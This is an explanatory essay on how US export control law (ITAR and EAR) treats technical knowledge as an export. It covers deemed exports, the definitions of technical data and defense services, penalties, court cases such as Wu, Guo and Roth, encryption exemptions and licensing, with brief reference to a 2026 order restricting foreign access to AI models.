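# Export control of technical knowledge in United States law, and what it implies for a superhuman AI advisor

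## How United States law treats information as an export

United States export control law governs which goods, software and technical information may go to which foreigners. The rules on information cover drawings, source code and spoken explanations. In June 2026 the government used them to bar foreign nationals from two AI models made by Anthropic.

Take an engineer at an American firm who has drawn a part for a military jet engine. She emails the drawing to a supplier in Munich. Then she shows it to the man at the next desk, a German citizen on a work visa, and explains how to make the part. No crate has passed through a port, and the second time nothing has even left the room. Both acts can need a government licence. (Lawyers call the second a deemed export. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a glossary for people at the university, counts demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits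 among the ways to commit one.)

Cases like hers occur. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Company to Pay $20 Million to Settle Export Violation Charges* describes an American company that settled with the State Department over alleged conduct between 2012 and 2018. The department charged the company with, among other things, sending technical data without authorisation to Germany and China, and to its own foreign employees.

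Both acts count as exports because of how Congress defined its terms. Under the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, to export an item is to send it out of the country "in any manner", or to release technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. An "item" can be a commodity, software or technology, and "technology" includes information, "in tangible or intangible form", needed to develop, produce or use an item. Under these definitions, a spoken explanation can be an export.

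### Two statutes, two departments

Most of the rules belong to two separate systems, the older of which covers arms. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 authorises the President to control the export of "defense articles and defense services" and to designate what counts as either. The U.S. Code calls the resulting list the United States Munitions List. The State Department runs this system through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR. Although ITAR now rests on the 1976 Act, the National Academies' *Appendix B* traces the regulations to 1954 and an earlier statute.

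The second system covers nearly everything else of concern to the government. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department controls "dual-use" items, meaning those with civilian uses as well as uses in the military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and maintains the Commerce Control List. Commerce can also restrict unlisted American items based on who will receive them or what the recipients will do with them (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The Treasury runs a third system, on sanctions, but its rules depend mainly on who the parties to a deal are and matter less here.

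The division between the State Department, which controls weapons, and the Commerce Department, which controls the rest, is only approximate. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) notes that jurisdiction over many types of military items had moved from the ITAR to the EAR. It also acknowledges that the two sets of rules developed over decades without much coordination, so they often use different words for the same purpose, or the same word in different senses. Covered information is "technical data" under the ITAR and "technology" under the EAR, and the two terms do not match exactly.

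The statutes also differ in emphasis. Congress told the officials who license arms to consider whether an export would contribute to an arms race, help someone build weapons of mass destruction, support terrorism or make a conflict more likely. It began the 2018 Act by telling the government to use controls only after fully considering their effect on the American economy, and only to the extent necessary.

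### Who needs a licence

Nobody may export an item on the Munitions List without a licence unless the regulations provide an exception, though the statute exempts certain exports by or for American government agencies. Anyone in the business of making, exporting or importing such items must also register with the government and pay a fee, even a manufacturer with no foreign customers. Under the Commerce Department's looser system, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the recipient and the intended use, and much trade goes ahead without one.

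Both systems apply to individuals as well as companies. Under the 2018 Act, a "person" can be a human being, such as a professor, or a firm, a partnership or any other organisation.

Commerce's statute and the State Department's regulation, which appears in eCFR's *Foreign person*, define "foreign person" in nearly the same way. An individual is a foreign person unless he or she is a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a member of certain protected groups such as refugees and people granted asylum. A company is a foreign person if it is neither incorporated nor organised to do business in the United States. The American subsidiary of a German manufacturer is therefore not a foreign person, but a German engineer it brings over on a visa is. That engineer is also a "United States person" under the 2018 Act, which applies the label to anyone in the country. He can therefore be the recipient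 of an illegal export and, if he passes the information on, an exporter himself.

Loyalty, employer and length of residence do not affect whether someone is a foreign person under the definition. Someone who has worked in Ohio for fifteen years on temporary visas is a foreign person, but a permanent resident is not, even if they received that status last week.

### Penalties, with fault and without

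A violation can lead to criminal or civil proceedings, which differ mostly in what the violator must have known. Criminal punishment requires a wilful act, and under both statutes the maximum is a fine of $1 million per violation, 20 years in prison for an individual, or both. The clause on civil fines in the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section of the 2018 Act contains no wilfulness requirement. It lets the Secretary of Commerce fine a person for each violation, after notice and the chance of a hearing.

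The Department of State (2025) set the maximum civil penalty for arms exports at $1,271,078 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For the EAR, BIS's *Penalties* page gives $374,474 or twice the value. Both amounts normally rise with inflation each January, but they did not in 2026 because a government shutdown had kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 price data that the formula requires. The White House budget director, Vought (2026), therefore told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep the 2025 levels. A law firm's note, Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026), lists both departments' penalties among those affected. Twice the transaction value can far exceed the fixed sum for a shipment of machine tools, but a conversation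 between colleagues may have no transaction value, in which case the fixed sum is the limit.

BIS can also deny a person's export privileges, which bars them from every transaction under the EAR and makes it unlawful for anyone else to take part in such a transaction with them. It can issue a temporary denial order of up to 180 days without first hearing from the person affected. I would guess most firms with customers abroad fear losing export privileges more than the fine.

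The courts have upheld liability without fault for export violations. In 1985 Iran Air ordered three American-made signal generators from a German supplier, collected them in Frankfurt and flew them to Iran. Nobody had obtained the American re-export licence that the shipment needed, and the invoice Iran Air received lacked the usual warning. The Commerce Department never tried to show that the airline had acted knowingly. An administrative law judge dismissed the charge and thought the facts could justify a warning at most, but the department overruled him and imposed the maximum fine at the time, $100,000. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman*, Ginsburg (1993), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed with the department that a civil penalty needs no proof of knowledge. But she sent the case back because the department had not given a reasoned basis for the amount.

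That ruling concerned an earlier statute. The same court, the D.C. Circuit (2022), reached a similar result under the 2018 Act when the courier company FedEx objected to strict liability for aiding and abetting other people's violations. FedEx had to make the difficult argument that Commerce had stepped outside its powers altogether, and the judges gave weight to the executive's judgement on national security. Some offences under the Act still require knowledge or intent, such as forwarding an item one knows to be part of a violation. But an engineer who shows a drawing to a colleague without asking about his immigration status can owe a civil fine, though her innocence affects the amount.

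A prison sentence requires a wilful violation, but "wilful" is a lower standard than one might expect. John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, had worked on plasma technology for aircraft under an Air Force contract. He let a foreign graduate student see technical data from the project, and his offences also included transporting restricted information, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. The Sixth Circuit upheld his conviction in *USA v. John Roth, et al* (Martin, 2011), finding it enough that he knew his conduct was unlawful. Roth then asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the government should have had to prove he knew the technology was on the Munitions List, as the Export Law Blog recounts.

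### Why the law reaches know-how

A state that wants to keep a rival from having good jet engines can refuse to sell it engines, and can also refuse to teach it how to make them. The best-known argument for controlling that knowledge is a Pentagon advisory report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report after its chairman, J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments. American law already covered technology by then, but Bucy complained that officials spent their time on the wrong things. The export office received more than two hundred licence requests a day and gave a routine product sale the same attention as a deal to teach someone a manufacturing process.

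Four subcommittees, on airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics, studied how technology moves between countries. All four concluded that design and manufacturing know-how is what raises a nation's capability. The report describes this know-how as "the detail of how to do things". Buying a finished product seldom teaches the buyer how to make the next one, because taking a device apart rarely reveals current design and production methods. Someone who has learned the process can build many products and improve on them. Because know-how cannot be taken back once it is taught, the task force put no faith in a buyer's promise to use it only for civilian ends.

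The subcommittees ranked 17 channels of transfer by effectiveness. Factories handed over ready to run and licences that included extensive teaching ranked highest. Engineering documents and consulting ranked around the middle, while product sales without maintenance data ranked low, near sales literature and trade exhibits. Channels ranked higher when the giver took a more active part. In the most effective relationships, the receiver asks for specific information, applies it, finds something new and returns with another question, often for years. This pattern is relevant to an AI that answers questions. The receiver also needs a clear goal, competent people and an industry able to supply parts and equipment. Know-how is much less useful to a country with none of these.

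So the task force wanted tight control over active teaching and a few critical machines, and quick approval for most product sales. It accepted that some undesirable transfers would occur, and it did not expect secrecy to last. Controls protect lead time, but when two countries are advancing along the same path, the gap narrows whatever the exporter does. The case for refusing an export was strongest when the technology involved a conceptual jump that the other side had not made.

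The Bucy report's evidence is the judgement of experienced practitioners. Bucy's group called its own ranking "obviously arbitrary", though the subcommittees agreed closely. Many members were executives of companies that stood to gain from freer product sales, but those companies also sold licences and factories, which the report wanted to restrict, so self-interest does not fully explain its conclusions. A more important limitation is the report's narrow scope. The group studied industrial firms dealing with Communist countries, and it found applied research far less important than production skill. Its argument is a good reason to control detailed instruction in how to make things, but a weaker reason to control scientific ideas. Published results and open research do largely fall outside the rules.

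### Export control and secrecy

Export control is separate from classification, the system of "secret" and "top secret" markings, though people often confuse the two. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or otherwise controls. People who handle classified information normally hold a clearance and have agreed to keep it secret. The Bucy report described classified weapons technology as the best protected, largely because few people know it and the government knows who they are.

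Export control has no such small circle. The engineer's drawing may carry no marking, her employer may have paid for every hour of the work, and she may have discovered the crucial detail herself. She is still bound. It falls to her or her firm to work out whether the drawing is on a control list, and no official need have looked at it first. On the other hand, she may hand an unclassified drawing to any American colleague without asking whether he has a clearance, since the restriction is on foreign recipients. (Nuclear weapon data follows its own statute, under which information can be restricted whoever produces it.)

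Requiring a licence before someone shares technical information raises a constitutional problem that a fine for shipping a crate does not. American courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders or licensing rules that stop speech in advance instead of punishing the speaker afterwards. A rule that an engineer must get permission before she explains a design to a colleague at the next desk looks much like a prior restraint.

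## Which information is controlled

The engineer with the jet engine part needed a licence only if her explanation was the kind of information that the rules cover, and to find that out she would have to start with the part. Both departments work backwards, from an object on a control list to the information that helps someone make, repair or run it. If the object leaves the list, the information goes with it. In July 2026 the State Department (2026) removed silencers for non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms from the Munitions List, with effect from November 20. An ordinary manufacturing drawing of such a silencer was therefore ITAR technical data on November 19 and stopped being so a day later, though nobody had changed a line of it. (Commerce's controls may still apply.)

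### Technical data under the ITAR

Section 120.33 of the ITAR, *Technical data*, mainly covers information required for any of ten activities involving a defense article, which means an item on the Munitions List. The activities include design, manufacture, testing, operation, maintenance and repair. The information can be in blueprints, photographs or written instructions. Any one activity is enough, so a manual that explains only how to operate a listed radar is technical data, even if it wouldn't help anyone build one.

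The definition also takes in classified information about listed items, software directly related to them, and any information under an invention secrecy order, with which the government can keep a patent application from publication. (Older cases cite these definitions under other section numbers, because the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) rule reorganised that part.)

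The definition excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles that schools, colleges and universities commonly teach. It also excludes anything in the public domain, general descriptions of a system, and basic marketing information on what an item does or is for, so a brochure may tell buyers that a missile finds its target by heat. A principle discovered last month is not commonly taught, however general it is, so it would have to fall outside the definition for another reason, such as having been published.

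A note to the Code of Federal Regulations section on the Munitions List says that whether the recipient intends a military or civilian use after export is not, by itself, a factor in whether the ITAR apply. For example, a drawing of a listed missile is the same technical data whether the recipient is an air force or a museum planning an exhibition.

### Technology under the EAR

The Commerce Department's test has more steps. The EAR define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, or to carry out certain narrower activities such as repairing it. Almost all the know-how in a factory would meet that definition. The General Technology Note, a supplement to the Commerce Control List, narrows what the list controls to technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item.

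Under the EAR, "required" technology is only the portion that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". The regulations give the example of a product that is controlled if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Production technologies A, B and C can together make a version that runs at 399, and adding D and E brings it to 400. Only D and E are "required", because they raise the product to the controlled level. In ordinary English the word would also cover A, B and C, since nobody could build the faster product without them.

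Technologies D and E also remain controlled when a manufacturer applies them to a less restricted product. Otherwise an exporter could teach the whole method while claiming to teach only how to make the slower version.

The EAR also define "use" narrowly, as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. BIS reads the "and" literally, so information must cover all six activities to count as "use" technology. A foreign student who learns only how to run a listed instrument in an American laboratory has usually not received "use" technology. But some entries on the list name single activities, and information about one of those is enough. Under the ITAR, by contrast, operating instructions for a listed weapon are technical data on their own.

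Unpublished technology that fails all these tests can still need a licence, since Commerce's restrictions on particular recipients and uses extend to unlisted items.

### Four answers about a thermal camera

Firefighters, building inspectors and soldiers use thermal cameras, which turn heat into a picture. The Commerce Control List describes the restricted ones by their technical characteristics. In *United States v. Zhi Yong Guo*, Graber (2011) quotes the entry for the cameras that a Beijing engineer tried to fly out of Los Angeles. The cameras contained a two-dimensional array of microbolometers, which are tiny plates that warm up when infrared light falls on them. The array responds to wavelengths from 8,000 to 14,000 nanometres.

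The list places lighter controls on such a camera if it takes no more than nine pictures a second. This example uses that frame rate as the only threshold.

A camera might cross that threshold if its plates respond faster to changes in heat. A plate's response time is τ = C/G, where C is its heat capacity and G is the rate at which it loses heat for each degree of extra warmth. A frame lasts about 111 milliseconds at nine frames a second and about 33 at thirty. Suppose a factory's plates have a response time of 50 milliseconds. They keep up at nine frames a second, but at thirty each picture still holds much of the previous one. If the factory can halve C by making the plates lighter, τ falls to 25 milliseconds and the thirty-frame camera becomes practical.

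Suppose a foreign person asks how to make such a camera, and the engineer could give any of the four answers below. The last column applies if the question is about a thermal rifle sight on the Munitions List instead.

| Answer | Fast civilian camera (EAR) | Listed rifle sight (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|
| "Warm objects give off infrared light. The light heats a plate, its electrical resistance changes, and a chip reads the change." | No control | No control |
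| "Response time is heat capacity divided by heat loss, so a lighter plate responds faster." | No control | No control |
| "Seal the array in a vacuum as follows," with a factory's unpublished pressures, temperatures and times. | Lighter control at most, because slow cameras need the same seal | Probably technical data |
| "Thin the plates as follows," with unpublished settings that bring τ from 50 to 25 milliseconds. | Control at the fast camera's level | Technical data |

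The explanation of how the sensor works and the formula are textbook physics, and none of the regimes controls them. Under the EAR, full control begins with the thinning step, which corresponds to D and E. The sealing recipe may have cost the factory more to develop and may be harder to copy, but it does not help a camera exceed nine frames a second.

Under the ITAR, control probably begins earlier, with the sealing recipe. The definition of technical data also uses the word "required", but has no clause about peculiar responsibility. In the ordinary sense of the word, information is required to manufacture a sight if a manufacturer cannot make the sight without it. A lawyer could argue for the narrower reading, but an exporter who relied on that argument would be taking a risk.

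Real cameras are more complicated. The Commerce list controls many detector arrays separately, so know-how for making the array can need a licence however slow the camera is. Some manufacturers also use electronics to limit a camera to nine frames a second, although its sensor could go faster. The knowledge needed to raise that camera's frame rate above the threshold may be trivial compared with the knowledge needed to build the camera. The test identifies the knowledge that makes the difference at the threshold, which may not be what a foreign manufacturer would find hardest to learn.

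Another question is which list a given camera belongs on. The State Department (2015) wanted a "bright line" between the two lists when it proposed to rewrite its category for optical and guidance equipment. It proposed to name weapon sights with certain infrared arrays on its own list.

### When the help itself needs a licence

The ITAR regulate assistance as well as information. Section 120.32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Defense service*, covers assistance, including training, given to a foreign person in designing, making, repairing, using or destroying a defense article. It separately covers furnishing technical data and the military training of foreign forces, including training in a classroom, by correspondence course or through "information publications and media of all kinds".

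Assistance is controlled separately from information, so help can need approval even when none of the information in it does. The State Department has long taken this position. The ITAR section on approvals for such assistance applies whether or not technical data is shared, and it gives the example of an American who relies entirely on public-domain information.

Suppose a company in Turin is designing the rifle sight and hires the engineer as a consultant, and she brings only textbooks. She uses the formula for response time to work out why the company's pictures smear, then tells its designers which layer to make lighter. Her help is a defense service even though the formula is public, because she chose the relevant knowledge and applied it to a foreign weapon. The Bucy report put this kind of active, back-and-forth teaching near the top of its ranking of ways to transfer know-how.

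It is harder to say how close the helper must be to the project. The textbook's author has hardly furnished assistance to the designers in Turin, whom she has never met. A professor who answers one emailed question from them is a more difficult case, and the definition sets no minimum amount of help.

Commerce has no general equivalent, but it can restrict what Americans do for particular foreign bodies. In December 2022, Congress widened that power from foreign military intelligence services to foreign military, security and intelligence services (State Department, 2024).

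The 2024 proposal would replace "including training" in the definition with "including training or consulting". The department explains this change more broadly than the words suggest, so that it would also cover providing a foreign person with the tools to conduct training in the American's place, or helping to develop such training. The proposal would add "disabling" and "degradation" to the listed activities, to make clear that cyber attacks on weapons are included. It would also add two new kinds of service to the Munitions List, intelligence assistance and military assistance, neither of which need involve a defense article. The department describes the method as "catch and release", in which a broad entry covers many activities and exceptions then exclude some of them.

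The law firm ArentFox Schiff welcomed the two new entries but wanted State to move one clarification from the commentary into the definition. State had already proposed revising the definition in 2011, 2013 and 2015, according to Holland & Knight (2025), and the 2011 proposal would have exempted assistance based only on public domain data. In September 2025 a final version of the 2024 proposal was still on the department's list of planned rules, and in June 2026 the old definition was still in force. State has since opened a wider review of the Munitions List and its related definitions, with comments due by November 30, 2026, according to the regulation-tracking service PRIA's *State Dept Seeks Comments on Secret Defense Export Form*. Until State issues a final rule, the definition still covers assistance based on public information.

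### Asking the government first

An exporter who cannot tell which department's rules apply can file a commodity jurisdiction request with the State Department, which consults the Defense and Commerce departments. Under the ITAR, the State Department is to give a preliminary response within ten working days. If it has not made a final determination after 45 days, the applicant may ask for faster treatment, but the 45 days are not a deadline. An exporter who already knows that the EAR apply can ask BIS for a classification, meaning the entry on the Commerce list that fits the item. The EAR give BIS 14 days to answer, but it can take longer. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS became slower on average at deciding licence applications, a related task, amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

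A classification from BIS does not settle whether an item falls under the State Department's jurisdiction. Lynch (2013), in *United States v. Wu*, describes the trouble this can cause. In February 2002 Commerce classified two models of phase shifter, a microchip that brings waves into line, as dual-use items. In August 2003 a Defense Department committee told the manufacturer orally that they should be under the ITAR. State did not issue a determination for one model until December 2007, and it never issued one for the other.

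### The objection that nobody can tell

A company called Chitron shipped those phase shifters to China without a licence in June 2006, after the Defense Department's oral advice but before State's determination. Zhen Zhou Wu, who founded the company, and Yufeng Wei, who managed its Massachusetts office, went to trial. Both were Chinese nationals. They argued that the Munitions List was unconstitutionally vague, because a criminal law must give an ordinary person fair notice of what it forbids. The list describes categories and does not name products. In an earlier case in the Western District of Wisconsin, the defendant had complained that he could not tell whether the charge concerned the standard or the certified version of a riflescope.

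Lynch, writing for the First Circuit, rejected the challenge. She reasoned that a list of product names would not work because manufacturers rename their products all the time. The category that covered Wu's chips depended on facts that a jury could investigate: whether the manufacturer had designed them for military use, whether they worked with other listed equipment, and whether they were in normal commercial use. She granted that the defendants had "a somewhat stronger case" on fair notice, because a phase shifter does not look like a weapon. But Wu and Wei ran a multimillion-dollar business that sought military customers, and Wu advertised himself as an expert on export rules. Their suppliers had warned them about the chips in paperwork that named the Munitions List category. They could have arranged for someone to file a commodity jurisdiction request. A criminal conviction also requires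 a wilful violation, which protects exporters who make honest mistakes.

She did not accept that disagreement among officials proves a rule vague. She wrote that two policemen may measure the same shotgun barrel and get different lengths, but this does not make the legal limit any less clear.

The court vacated both Munitions List convictions because the trial judge had told the jury to accept State's finding, made after the shipments, that the chips were on the list. Lynch held that the government cannot settle an element of a crime that way. The court upheld the convictions for electronic converters on the Commerce list. The entry for those converters gave a temperature range, minus 55 to 125 degrees Celsius, that anyone could compare with the manufacturer's data sheet.

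The Ninth Circuit had reasoned similarly in the thermal camera case two years earlier. Guo complained that he would have had to read a statute, an executive order and two regulations together to learn that his conduct was a crime. Graber replied that "complexity is not the same as vagueness", and that prosecutors had to prove Guo knew he needed a licence for that particular camera. Mike Deal, a reader of Export Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Export Statute against Vagueness Challenge* (2011), objected that prosecutors point to the knowledge requirement when defendants call the rules vague, but argue that a general sense of illegality is enough when they have to prove knowledge. His objection has some merit, because in Roth's case the Sixth Circuit had found it enough that the professor knew his conduct was unlawful, which is much less than Graber described.

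Wu and Guo involved hardware, and the courts' reasons fit know-how less well. A spoken explanation doesn't come with warnings like those on the paperwork for Chitron's chips. An engineer can look up a converter's temperature range in a data sheet, but no document records whether a process step is "peculiarly responsible" for a camera's speed. To work that out, she also has to know how slower cameras are made, perhaps including her competitors'. She can ask the government, but the answer takes weeks and her colleague is waiting. The wilfulness requirement also doesn't protect her from a civil fine. Lynch judged the rules only as they applied to Wu and Wei, an approach she limited to cases outside the First Amendment, so a defendant on trial for what he told someone might be able to attack them more broadly.

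## When telling someone counts as exporting

Suppose the engineer has established that her settings for thinning a camera's plates are controlled technology. She can keep them in a notebook without a licence, because she needs one only to send them abroad or to release them to a foreign person. It is usually obvious when something has left the country, but it can be much harder to tell whether she has released it to a foreign person.

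Under the EAR, as BIS publishes them, technology can be released to a foreign person in two ways. One is an exchange in speech or writing, so reading the settings aloud to the German colleague is enough. The other is an inspection that reveals technology to him. BIS's archived *"Deemed Export" FAQs* described this second kind more broadly, treating technology as released once it is "available to foreign nationals for visual inspection". In its 2016 rule on definitions, BIS said that the inspection must actually reveal technology. A brief look at a machine does not necessarily teach the viewer how to build it, and some of what he sees may not be controlled technology. On this reading, a factory tour could be a release to a visiting process engineer but not to a visiting mayor.

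If someone works out the settings for himself, no one has transferred them to him. The FAQs say that a foreign inventor in the United States needs no deemed export licence for his own invention, "because no transfer has occurred". If he then explains the invention to a colleague from a third country, that is a release.

The EAR's deemed export rule covers source code, the text that programmers write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. A German employee in Ohio can therefore run a controlled simulation program at his desk, but his employer may need a licence before he reads its source code. Sending the same program to Munich can still be an export, because the rule on shipments abroad covers software in either form. The ITAR have no matching exception for object code.

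The ITAR otherwise define release in nearly the same words. CustomsMobile's *Release*, a reprint of the regulation, lists inspections that reveal technical data and oral or written exchanges of it, then adds two acts involving "access information", such as passwords and decryption keys. One is using that information to let a foreign person see unencrypted technical data, and the other is using it to decrypt technical data outside the United States. An American who decrypts a file of technical data while alone in a Munich hotel room has therefore released it, though an exemption may cover her.

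### Access that nobody uses

A release happens when a foreign employee sees the technology. A company's server may hold thousands of drawings that he could open but never does. BIS said in 2016 that such "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

Three commenters wanted the regulation itself to say this more explicitly. BIS declined, on the ground that the intent was clear and more words would only complicate the text. So an exporter who relies on the point is relying on the word "reveals" and on BIS's explanation of it, which BIS could revise more easily than the regulation. Without that reading, a firm might need a licence for every foreign employee with a network account. Even with it, a firm has to know what its employees opened, and a log that records only who could open a folder will not help much. (The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models raises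 a similar question, since someone can have access to a model and never ask it about anything controlled.)

If someone steals the drawings, BIS holds the thief responsible. Under the EAR, anyone who uses a password to get technology for himself or someone else has caused its release, even if he did not know the database held anything controlled. BIS compares the company that stored the files to the first exporter of a machine, who does not cause someone else's later re-export. The company is liable only if it took part, for example by conspiring with the thief or by storing the files in the database knowing he would take them.

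Under the EAR, an employee who lends out a password needs authorisation if she knows that an unlicensed release will result. The ITAR have no such condition about knowledge. Anyone who gives a foreign person the key to encrypted technical data needs authorisation if the key can open it, so for encrypted files the ITAR come close to controlling potential access.

### Encrypted files

A cloud storage provider may move a backup from Virginia to Ireland without telling the customer. Read literally, the rules would treat every such move as an export of the customer's drawings, so both departments have exempted properly encrypted data.

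Under the EAR, sending, taking or storing technology is not an export if the technology is unclassified and end-to-end encrypted. The encryption must meet a federal standard, FIPS 140-2 or its successor, or be at least as effective. The owner also must not intentionally store the data in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, but data passing through such a country on the internet do not count as stored there.

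"End-to-end" means that the data stay encrypted between the sender's security boundary and the recipient's, and that no third party, including a cloud provider carrying the data, gets the means to decrypt them. BIS first proposed to forbid any decryption in transit. Companies replied that their own systems often decrypt and re-encrypt a file several times along the way, without any outsider seeing it. The final rule allows this inside a security boundary, which can include a company's systems in one country but cannot cross a national border.

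The ITAR exemption, in eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, is narrower. It does not cover data sent to a person in an embargoed country, or sent from one. The intended recipient must be the sender, or an American in the United States, or someone who already has authorisation.

In both systems, the exemption covers sending the encrypted file but not a foreign person reading it. If the engineer emails her encrypted camera recipe to Munich, the email is not an export under the EAR. But when the supplier decrypts and reads the recipe, the technology reaches a foreign person, and that requires any licence that an ordinary export to Germany would require.

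### Which country the listener counts as

A deemed export needs a licence only if sending the same technology to the listener's country would need one. The departments therefore have to assign each foreign person a country, and they do it differently. The EAR use the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to Boston College's summary, the ITAR treat a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency.

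Suppose a materials scientist was born in Iran as an Iranian citizen, moved to Toronto, became a Canadian citizen and now works in Ohio on a visa. Under the EAR she counts as Canadian, and most technology can go to Canada without a licence. Under the ITAR, telling her controlled technical data is an export to both Canada and Iran, and the State Department's policy is to refuse arms exports to Iran. Her employer could probably show her the camera recipe without a licence, but is unlikely ever to be allowed to show her the rifle sight.

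In 2022 the State Department proposed to count only current citizenships and residencies. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the change would help only people who have given up their earlier citizenship. According to Baker McKenzie's *State Department Proposes Changes to ITAR Nationality Rule*, the department wanted to let more former citizens of proscribed countries take part in ITAR work. The ITAR still count former citizenships. The table applies the three approaches to the scientist and to variations on her case.

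| The scientist's status | EAR | ITAR | ITAR under the 2022 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian, then Canadian, and still holds both citizenships | Canada | Canada and Iran | Canada and Iran |
| Iranian, then Canadian, and has renounced Iranian citizenship | Canada | Canada and Iran | Canada |
| Iranian citizen with permanent residency in Canada | Canada | Canada and Iran | Canada and Iran |
| Canadian from birth, later acquired Iranian citizenship as well | Iran | Canada and Iran | Canada and Iran |
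| Any of these, with a US green card | No deemed export | No deemed export | No deemed export |

The fourth row shows how mechanical the EAR's test is. She may have lived in Toronto all her life and acquired Iranian citizenship only by marrying, but the most recent status she obtained decides the matter. On its *Deemed exports* page, however, BIS tells employers with uncertain cases to ask the agency, which will look at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties to see which country has the stronger claim. Its example of uncertainty is a sign of involvement with missile or nuclear programmes, so this is not a routine review for people with two passports.

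Whether a firm needs a licence to share technology with someone can depend on that person's employer as well as their nationality. The archived FAQs discuss an Indian who once worked for an organisation on the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign bodies that face special restrictions. An American firm that hires him needs a licence only for technology that would need one for India. But if he is on sabbatical and still employed by the listed organisation, telling him something counts as telling the organisation, so the firm needs a licence even for technology that could otherwise go to India without one.

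The rules still apply after the technology leaves the United States. If the Munich supplier lawfully receives the camera recipe and shows it to an Indian engineer on its staff, this is a "deemed reexport" to India under the EAR. The supplier needs no further licence if India could have received the recipe without one. There are also exemptions for regular employees, which are fairly simple for people who are nationals only of certain close allies. For others, the supplier can rely on a security clearance from its own government, or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with embargoed countries and keep the records for at least five years.

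### Applying for permission

A firm that wants to share controlled technology with a foreign employee has to apply for a licence that names the employee. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) allow only one person per application. The firm sends the employee's passport, visa and work authorisation, along with a résumé that covers education, jobs, publications and military service and explains every gap. A letter must set out what technology the employee will receive, where, in what form and for what work, and "for research purposes" is too vague a description of the work. The form also requires a dollar value for the export, and BIS suggests entering $1.

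BIS regulates the sharing of controlled technology, not hiring, so not every foreign employee needs an application. The archived FAQs describe a company with two divisions that handle controlled technology and several that don't. The company would probably need licences for the foreign engineers in those two divisions, but not for office staff who don't normally encounter the technology. It might also need one for a technical manager based elsewhere if the job involves the controlled work.

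A licence for one German engineer does not cover the Indian engineer at the next bench, so the application also includes a technology control plan explaining how the firm will keep the technology from unauthorized people. The plan typically identifies the rooms and computers that hold the technology and the people who may use them, and describes badges, passwords, training and the handling of visitors. Universities write such plans too. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* guide says that most university work involves no deemed export, often because of the exclusion for open research, but it asks for a review when, for example, a sponsor supplies proprietary controlled technology or a foreign researcher will learn to repair certain equipment.

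BIS's stated policy is to approve an application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the applicant accepts the conditions. The employee must promise in writing to get any authorisation the EAR require before passing the technology on. The firm normally reports each year on any change in the employee's job or immigration status, and the licence expires when the visa does. If the employee gets a green card, the firm no longer needs a licence. The State Department runs its own licensing system, and eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* covers oral and visual disclosure as well as documents.

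Sources disagree about how long licensing takes. According to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, other agencies have 30 days to comment once BIS refers an application to them, and disagreements go up through two committees. By statute the government must settle an application within 90 days or refer it to the President. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, BIS said it processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025 and called the work expeditious. A July 2026 letter to the agency, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), put the average processing time that year at 62 days, up from 38 in 2023. Exporters in the CSIS survey reported waiting far longer than 38 days, but many of them dealt in semiconductors, which get closer scrutiny.

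These figures cover licences of every kind. Deemed exports are a small part of the total, and Chinese nationals have long been the largest group they affect. A two-month wait makes a shipment of machine tools late, but it can leave a new engineer on the payroll and unable to do the job.

### How cases come to light

Roth, the Tennessee professor, went to prison for sharing information about plasma devices for drones, largely on his own campus, with graduate students from China and Iran. In 2006 he also took project material on a lecture trip to China, although the university's export control officer had warned him that the rules covered the work. Prosecutors did not have to show that either student had passed anything to a government, because under the definitions the export was complete when the student received the data.

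Companies have mostly paid fines. FindLaw's *Bureau of Information and Security Announces Final Penalty Guidance Rule* describes a 2004 settlement with New Focus, of San Jose, California. The company had shipped amplifiers to the Czech Republic, Singapore and Chile without licences, and US Customs stopped the shipments. While investigating its own conduct, New Focus discovered that two Iranian employees and one Chinese employee had been exposed to controlled manufacturing technology. It reported this itself, and BIS substantially reduced the penalty because of the disclosure. The company paid $200,000 to settle both the shipments and the employees' exposure.

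Suntek Microwave's case was much more serious. According to the charges, the company brought three Chinese nationals to its factory to learn the technology and take it home, and trained Chinese employees without licences. It had also exported military-capable amplifiers to China using false statements about the end user. The company pleaded guilty and was fined more than $339,000, which took nearly all its assets. Suntek and its president each lost their export privileges for twenty years. The $20 million settlement with the State Department likewise covered both releases to foreign employees and data sent abroad.

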